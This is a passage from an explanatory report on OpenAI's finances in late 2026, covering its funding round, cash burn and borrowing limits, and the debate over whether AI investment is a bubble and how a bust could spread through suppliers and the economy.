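OpenAI is therefore not about to run out of cash, even if its revenue stops growing. If it lists in 2027 and Amazon pays the other $35 billion, in the second case its money would last until about May 2028, not counting any money the listing raised.

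The second case is probably too pessimistic. With less revenue, OpenAI would owe Microsoft a smaller revenue share and need fewer machines to serve its customers. But using fewer machines saves money only if OpenAI hasn't already promised to pay for them. How far it could cut the $145 billion depends on its unpublished contract terms.

### A round that went from $30 billion to $20 billion

In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, according to the Financial Times report that Landymore describes. By early November it was aiming for up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Friar disputed the higher valuation in a television interview, saying it had come from a media report and never from OpenAI, as Ehsan reported.

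By November 6, OpenAI had received the first $11 billion from investors including SoftBank and MGX, which had both backed it before. The remaining $9 billion had still not arrived at the start of December, and OpenAI had given investors more time to decide.

The lower valuation of $1.25 trillion was still about 47% above March's $852 billion, in line with Friar's description of it as almost 50% higher. The comparison is fair because the March figure included the money OpenAI had just raised, while the $1.25 trillion excludes new money, so the difference shows how much the existing shares gained. OpenAI had difficulty finding buyers at a price that had risen this much in eight months, while AI shares were falling.

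Investors complained to the Financial Times that they could see little of OpenAI's finances and that it was using cash too quickly. An adviser to wealthy investors said none of their clients wanted to invest. Two investors thought OpenAI might have to list at less than $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved soon. In that case, anyone who bought before the listing could face a loss within months, so even investors who believed in the company had reason to wait.

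Anthropic's listing gave investors an alternative to OpenAI, with published accounts and shares they could sell on any trading day. In early December its market value was about $1.4 trillion. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

Revenue alone does not justify that view. OpenAI's price was about 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, compared with 21 times for Anthropic. But if OpenAI's revenue is scaled up to include partners' sales, in the same proportion as the $68 billion figure, its ratio falls to about 23 and most of the apparent premium disappears. The main difference was profitability, as Anthropic was close to breaking even while OpenAI lost $1.35 for every dollar of revenue.

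OpenAI responded by pointing to its growth, especially in sales to businesses. Friar said in the November interview that the company had grown 70% from the second quarter to the third and that its enterprise business had doubled. The 70% must refer to something like annualized revenue, since actual revenue rose by less than 50%. She also said that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and that revenue was split about equally between consumers and businesses. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, acknowledged a slowdown in the first half of the year but said growth had picked up after the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol in June (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

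If, as OpenAI told investors, half of the $50 billion came from businesses and that half had grown 107% in the quarter, annual sales to businesses had risen from about $12 billion to $25 billion in three months. But these figures cover July to September, so they do not refute the December report that businesses had since stopped increasing their spending as fast as OpenAI expected. They also do not resolve the complaint about cash, because the burn surged in the same half-year that the enterprise business doubled.

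### Why OpenAI cannot easily borrow instead

OpenAI plans to raise money in the debt markets, Dina reported, but it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. A rating is an agency's published opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Many pension funds, insurers and bond funds have rules that limit or forbid holding unrated debt. An unrated company therefore has fewer potential lenders, who must study its finances themselves and can ask for higher interest.

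A credit rating might not help OpenAI much. Oracle, which is profitable and rated one step above junk, paid 6.70% on its 30-year bonds in February. OpenAI, which expects to burn $40 billion next year, would probably get a lower rating and pay a higher interest rate.

A risky borrower can usually get a lower interest rate by pledging assets that the lender can take and sell if the borrower defaults. The joint venture at Abilene did this, but OpenAI has very little to pledge. At the end of 2025 about four fifths of its assets were cash and securities, and borrowing against cash it is about to spend makes little sense. Its models and software are valuable to OpenAI, but a lender would struggle to sell them at a good price after the company had failed, especially once competitors had released better ones. Future subscriptions are also weak security, since most subscribers can cancel at any time.

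In a bankruptcy, suppliers could also claim damages for broken contracts, and their claims would normally rank equally with an unsecured lender's. OpenAI had $665 billion of purchase commitments in March, so these claims could far exceed everything it had borrowed, even after the suppliers had resold some of the capacity.

OpenAI cannot borrow against the machines it depends on, because they are now security for its partners' loans. Friar did not mention this drawback of the light balance sheet in January. Owning the capacity it was using at the end of 2025 would have cost OpenAI about $72 billion. Borrowing two thirds of that, as the Abilene venture did, would have raised $48 billion, slightly more than its entire cash burn for 2026. By renting, OpenAI avoided having to find the other $24 billion itself and taking on debt that it would have owed even if its customers left.

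The partners may not be able to keep borrowing for it indefinitely either. SoftBank's SB Energy postponed its own stock market listing in September because investors would not accept the $50 billion valuation it wanted, according to a report cited by Cape Fear Advisors. If such partners cannot raise money, OpenAI will have to pay more of the construction costs upfront, wait longer for capacity or do without it.

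## Whether AI investment is a bubble: the evidence in late 2026

Investors who hesitated to fund OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 may have doubted only that company, or may have been losing faith in AI investment generally. In the same weeks, economists were arguing about whether AI investment was a bubble.

A very useful technology can still be in a bubble. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, said that AI would transform the economy but that "we're also in a bubble", according to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI's double bubble trouble*. Suppose a data centre costs $50 billion and saves its users $100 billion, but competition limits what its owners can collect from them to $30 billion. Society is $50 billion better off, but the owners have lost $20 billion. So evidence that AI works doesn't settle whether investors have overpaid.

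### A bubble index built from The Economist

The most widely quoted figure of the autumn was a 97% chance that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026. It comes from a paper by Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of the University of Cambridge (Roush, 2026, *Business journalists and bubbles*).

The researchers used large language models to analyze about 796,000 articles from The Economist, of which about 468,000 discussed financial markets in some depth. The models scored each of those market articles for signs of speculation, such as particular financial indicators and the intensity of the story told about an investment (Wilkins, *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, 2026). The researchers then compared the scores with 22 bubbles in ten countries, including the railway mania of the 1840s and the housing boom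 before 2008 (Techkoll, *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent*, 2026).

Three statistical models turned the scores into probabilities. The one behind the 97% is a dynamic factor model, which in its standard form treats every score as a noisy reading of a single hidden quantity:

sᵢₜ = λᵢ × fₜ + eᵢₜ

Here sᵢₜ is score i in month t, fₜ is the hidden quantity (how bubble-like the market is), λᵢ is how strongly score i responds to fₜ, and eᵢₜ is noise. A second equation makes fₜ change gradually from month to month. When many scores rise together, the model's estimate of fₜ rises, whereas a rise in only one score is mostly counted as noise.

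Wilkins reports that this index stood at 94% before the dot-com crash. A Chinese-language report from Russian state media, 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), gives 92% for the peak in 2000, perhaps because it refers to a different month. The other two models gave only about 40% for September 2026. Anyone with no reason to prefer one of the three models might average them, which gives 59%.

The paper's "crying wolf" finding explains why the researchers needed an index. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, three and a half times the true frequency of 5.7%. According to the Financial Times article that Roush quotes, the implied chance never fell below 12%, and there were bubble warnings in every month of the 170 years. The useful signal was a change in the volume of warnings. Grotteria therefore looks at whether journalists "are warning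 louder than usual", and he thinks they are.

It is unclear how well the test behind the 97% figure works. 中财网's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026) reports that the index picked up the signal in 74% of bubble periods, while Techkoll describes the same figure as a share of comparisons. If Techkoll is right, the index was probably higher for the bubble period in 74% of comparisons between a bubble period and an ordinary one, against 50% for guessing. The index also reduced the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next 12 months by 11%, so a forecast that is typically wrong by 20 percentage points would be wrong by about 18. Both results show some predictive power, but not enough to justify 97% confidence.

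The Russian report adds that a crash followed every time the index passed 40% to 50%, but there have not been many bubbles to test it on. Even over 22 separate episodes, an index that gave a false alarm 13% of the time would have a perfect record about once in 20 tries. The two lower readings for 2026 are also only at the bottom of the 40% to 50% range.

The articles run only from 1843 to 2013. The researchers used other data to project the index forward to September 2026, so the AI reading is only as reliable as those data.

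### Why alarm in the press is weak evidence of a crash

In its article on the research, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), London Business School tells business leaders to prepare for a crash. This goes further than the index does, because none of the three probabilities is the chance of an imminent crash, as The Intellectualist (2026) points out in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*.

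Other research suggests that talk of a bubble is often badly timed. According to *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*, in the newsletter klementoninvesting, press talk of a bubble in Yahoo shares intensified about a year before the shares peaked, and had fallen to about half its 1997 and 1998 level by the time they collapsed. GameStop in 2021 was an exception, as journalists called it a bubble throughout its rise. Evidence Investor reports similar results from research on more than 5,000 stock market crashes, and notes that US searches for "AI bubble" rose 950% in 2025. Anyone who sold AI shares when those searches peaked, in early November 2025, would have been about a year early.

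These findings don't contradict the Economist index, because loud warnings can be a good sign that a bubble exists even if they are a poor guide to whether it is about to burst. But journalists get their views partly from share prices, each other and the same economists who appear in surveys and podcasts, so treating the press and economists as separate sources exaggerates how much independent evidence there is.

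### Testing whether prices feed on themselves

Economists can also look for bubbles in prices alone. The usual method asks whether the gap between a share price and its normal relation to profits or dividends tends to widen of its own accord. In its simplest form, the equation is

yₜ = ρ × yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where yₜ is this month's gap, yₜ₋₁ is last month's and eₜ is news that nobody could have predicted. If ρ is 0.95, a gap of 10 shrinks to about 5 within a year. If ρ is 1, it stays at 10 until something happens. If ρ is 1.05, it grows to 18, because investors are buying largely on the strength of earlier rises. A right-tailed unit root test checks whether ρ exceeds 1 by more than chance would explain, and running it over many different periods gives dates for when the explosive growth began and ended. *A three-step machine learning approach to predict market bubbles with financial news* (2025)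 uses a test of this kind to date past bubbles in the S&P 500.

The test's weak point is the word "normal". If investors learn over several months that AI will earn far more than they thought, prices can accelerate for a good reason, and the test may still indicate a bubble. Distinguishing the two cases would require a reliable estimate of future profits, which are themselves in dispute.

*Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles* (2025) compared scientists' citation networks and market data from the dot-com years with those from 2017 to 2024. The patterns differed too much to be used for forecasting. It concluded that either there was no AI bubble or the bubble was taking a form not seen before. This does not settle the question, and the data end before most of the borrowing.

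### Who is selling shares

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor, looks for signs of a bubble in what companies do with their own shares. In January 2026 he said there was no AI bubble. By November he put the chance of one at 70% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*).

Lamont looks for four signs of a bubble: overvaluation, a widespread belief that there is a bubble, inflows of new money, and companies issuing shares. In January only share issuance was missing. Executives know their businesses better than outsiders do, so if they are buying back shares, they probably don't think the price is too high. US companies bought back a net $69 billion of shares in the year to November 2025, but issued a net $2.4 trillion in the following year.

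SpaceX accounts for nearly all of that net issuance. Lamont's method counts a newly listed company at its full market value, so SpaceX's June listing added $2.2 trillion. Without it, net issuance was $192 billion. Seven of the largest technology companies issued a net $276 billion, while all other US companies apart from SpaceX were still buying back a net $84 billion. Lamont puts total issuance at 3.1% of the market's value, below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021. Without SpaceX, it was roughly 0.25%.

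The change is real but concentrated in companies that are building data centres, which have an obvious reason to sell shares whatever the price, because they need money for construction. Meta, for instance, plans to raise nearly $98 billion to pay for AI. Lamont told Fortune he wasn't sure whether executives were selling because shares were expensive or because they needed the money, and that it "could be both".

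His argument about valuation may be the better one. Real long-term interest rates rose by about one percentage point in 2026, which makes distant profits worth less today. If a company's profits grow steadily forever, its value is next year's profit divided by the gap between investors' required return and the growth rate. Widening that gap from 4 to 5 percentage points cuts the value by 20%. AI companies expect most of their profits far in the future, so higher rates reduce their value more than that of most companies. Even so, Lamont judged the market "not absurdly overvalued".

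One of his conditions for certainty was a successful listing by Anthropic. The company listed within days of his remarks, but its shares soon fell 12% in a single day.

### What the economists disagree about

Gary Gensler, an MIT economist and former head of the SEC, told CNN in November that "it's already a bubble". He pointed to spending on AI infrastructure, which some estimates put at $800 billion a year, and argued that heavy investment in a new technology always eventually retrenches (Landymore, 2026, *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*). His argument rests on history and would have applied equally well a year earlier.

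Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, says AI investment is "probably" a bubble. In *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation that Krugman (2026) published, he said he and his colleague Ryan Cummings had found a gap between what AI companies were spending and any plausible projection of their earnings. They had also become worried about borrowing since they first wrote about the gap in October 2025. Bernstein had sold his SpaceX shares, but he expects AI to raise productivity, perhaps enormously.

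Jason Furman, who held the same post under President Obama, said his view on the question changes from day to day. He sees little to stop customers leaving an AI company. Google could win 90% of the search market, but someone who finds Claude too expensive can switch to ChatGPT, and can even use Claude to help with the move. He also thinks older models are good enough for most purposes. If he is right, an AI company has to keep spending on better models without being able to charge most people more for them.

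Furman is reluctant to call AI a bubble partly because he called Tesla one in April 2017, and its shares have since risen by about 2,000%. He also pointed out that a small chance of an enormous success can justify a high price. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would be fairly priced if it had a 10% chance of being worth $15 trillion and were otherwise worth nothing.

The chance of spectacular success might justify high share prices, but it can't justify loans in the same way. A bank that finances a data centre gets back only its loan and interest, however successful AI becomes, so it needs the ordinary outcomes to be good enough for the loan to be repaid. Much of the money behind OpenAI's computing power comes from loans of this kind.

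Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate, called himself "surprisingly uncertain" about whether AI is a bubble. The dot-com companies that spent most on a great technology captured little of the gain, and he finds it hard to see why AI would differ. But he doesn't see the popular craze of the late 1990s, when bars showed financial news instead of sport, and most of the spending comes from established companies. Lamont, by contrast, counts inflows of new money among the signs of a bubble already present. Both may be right if the money is coming more from professional investors and index funds than from amateurs.

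In an October essay for Foreign Affairs, which IPP评论 summarized, Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, argued that AI shares were overvalued and too widely held, and that the industry had invested and borrowed too much. He expected leases and other off-balance-sheet obligations to grow by about $3 trillion over ten years. Sharma also attributed more than half of US corporate profits to the government's deficit, which is over 6% of output. Much of what a government spends beyond its tax revenue ends up as profit. If bond investors demanded higher interest rates, both the deficit and the data centres would become harder to finance.

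### The case that prices are justified

According to Wood, in *Are we in an AI bubble?*, four professors at the business school INSEAD concluded that AI was not yet in a bubble because profits had mostly kept up with share prices. In a classic bubble, share prices rise much faster than profits.

An investment boom raises profits before anyone knows whether the investment was worthwhile. Suppose a cloud company buys $35 billion of chips that cost $14 billion to make. The chip maker reports a $21 billion profit immediately, while the cloud company spreads its cost over five years and reports a $7 billion expense in the first. If no customer ever uses the chips, the two companies still report a combined profit of $14 billion that year, but the remaining $28 billion of expenses over the next four years turns it into a $14 billion loss. Nvidia's profits are real, but they don't show whether its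 customers will earn back what they spend on chips.

Revenue from the people who use AI is better evidence, and until the autumn it was very strong. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $29 billion at the end of 2025. Their sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $27 billion, an annual rate of $108 billion, or 3.7 times as much. By the rough calculation applied earlier to 2025's forecasts, the $2.9 trillion of infrastructure that Morgan Stanley expected by 2028 would need roughly $640 billion a year in revenue. The two companies would have to grow sixfold to supply all of that, but Google, Microsoft, Meta and others also earn money from AI. Growth close to the pace of early 2026 would reach that total sooner than needed.

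Anthropic also came close to breaking even while growing this fast. That weakens the claim that AI companies can find customers only by selling below cost, though it doesn't strengthen the case for OpenAI, which still sold below cost.

### Whether demand has kept up with the chips

One way to check for overbuilding is to compare how fast capacity and sales are growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Newer chips are much better at running AI agents, so the world's capacity for that work grew faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that pace, it would have grown about 2.6-fold between the end of 2025 and the middle of the third quarter of 2026, while the two leading companies' revenue grew 3.7-fold. Some of that revenue growth may have been taken from competitors, and Anthropic's figures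 include its partners' share of sales. But these figures showed no sign of a glut, and the rise in GPU rents early in the year pointed to a shortage.

The news from October onwards was worse. OpenAI's annualized revenue stopped growing, and Landymore describes businesses that were startled by their AI bills and set tighter limits or moved some work to cheaper Chinese models. One company reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in a single month. A customer that caps its budget may still use more AI each year as prices fall, but it will not supply the revenue growth that suppliers were counting on. In October, Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day after reporting slower search advertising growth than investors had expected.

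Two months of flat sales at one company do not establish that the industry has built too much. Chip rents would be a more direct test. An older Nvidia chip should rent for less once a better one is on sale, so a falling rent for a three-year-old model is consistent with a shortage. A fall in rents for the newest chips would be much more worrying. Unsold servers are a sign of too many chips if a building with electricity is ready and nobody wants to rent them, but if they are still waiting for such a building, the industry is short of power.

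### Falling AI costs and long contracts

AI is getting cheaper so quickly that any long contract is risky. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a dollar today would cost less than eight cents next year.

Customers will spend more in total if they respond by using more than 13 times as much AI, and less if they use less than that. The effect on a company with a fixed contract also depends on why costs fell. Better software and smaller models let existing machines do more work, but new chips help only those who have them.

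Suppose that in one year software makes AI ten times cheaper and new chips make it another 1.3 times cheaper, or 13 times cheaper overall. An AI company rents a gigawatt for $13 billion a year, close to the average price of OpenAI's Oracle contract, and sells $10 billion of services from it. A year later its machines can do ten times as much work, but competition has cut the price of each task 13-fold.

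| Growth in use | Machines in use | Revenue | Rent owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 50% | $3.8 billion | $13 billion |
| 10-fold or more | 100% | $7.7 billion | $13 billion |

Even with every machine in use, the company earns less than before, because a rival with the latest chips can do the same work for $10 billion a year. If chips kept improving at that rate, a rival signing a contract in the fifth year would pay only $4.6 billion. A five-year price will usually allow for some of this decline because both sides expect it, but there is a risk that costs will fall faster than they expected.

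Actual results from 2023 to 2025 were much more favourable than the example. OpenAI's revenue stayed at around $10 billion per gigawatt, even though the price of any given capability collapsed. Customers moved to better models, which need more computing power for each answer, and found new uses such as coding agents. OpenAI also kept adding newer machines.

The case for long contracts depends on whether customers will keep moving to better models. Furman's point about fast cars is a reason to think many won't. Programmers may pay for the best available model for years, but someone who wants help with an email may have had a good enough model for some time. OpenAI's sales surged in the quarter when it cut prices steeply and then stalled, which is consistent with either possibility.

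Under a fixed contract, the AI company bears this risk until it can no longer pay. The supplier then has to resell the capacity at the new price, when the machines are worth least.

### How far the losses could spread

The table shows what suppliers might lose if OpenAI failed. It applies two hypothetical resale prices to the $665 billion of purchase commitments OpenAI had in March 2026 and to its Oracle contract's average of $60 billion a year.

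| | OpenAI fails but demand holds up | The whole industry has overbuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Resale price, as a share of the contract price | 80% | 40% |
| Suppliers' loss on all commitments | $133 billion | $399 billion |
| Oracle's loss per year | $12 billion | $36 billion |

These losses would be spread over many years, and suppliers could avoid some of them by cancelling construction they hadn't started. In the first case, Oracle would be badly hurt but could probably carry on. In the second, it would lose more each year than the $32 billion of cash its whole business generated in fiscal 2026.

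The loans for Oracle's sites in Abilene, New Mexico, Texas and Wisconsin total about $66 billion. If Oracle stopped paying rent and the sites were worth half the loans, banks and funds would lose about $33 billion. That could ruin a private credit fund, and it would make other lenders reluctant to finance data centres, even those with financially sound tenants.

For the economy as a whole, falling share prices would matter much more than bad loans. On the Bank of England's figures, a 40% fall in AI shares would take almost 18% off the S&P 500. US shares are worth more than twice the country's annual output, so a fall of that size across the whole market would wipe out about $12 trillion, or 40% of annual output. The dot-com crash wiped out about $5 trillion, roughly half of annual output at the time. By a common rule of thumb, people eventually cut spending by about three cents for each dollar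 they lose on shares, which would lower US spending by about 1.2% of output. The drop in spending would be smaller to the extent that foreigners own the shares.

The end of the building boom would add less to the loss than the boom's size suggests. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman estimated that data-centre construction had raised US output by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports, or by about 0.6% including the effect of higher share prices. Undoing the boom would therefore lower output by about 0.6%. A crash could lower it further, because shares may fall below where they started and frightened lenders also cut off other borrowers. Adding the 0.3% from construction to the 1.2% gives a loss of 1.5%, before any cut in lending. That would nearly halt growth in an economy that normally grows by about 2% a year.

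In *After the Bubble Bursts* (2026), Krugman wrote that a burst AI bubble "will almost surely cause a recession", probably a deeper one than followed the 1990s technology boom, with unemployment staying high for several years. Gensler thought the result might be a soft recession or "something more dramatic". The investment firm GMO (2026) predicted in January that the bubble would end in "a major stumble for the economy", though at the time it saw none of the usual signs of a market top, such as a collapse of the most speculative shares.

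Because American companies import chips and equipment, some of the damage from a bust would fall on other countries instead of the United States. Foreign factories would lose sales if those companies stopped ordering, and Sharma expects a bust to spread first to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.
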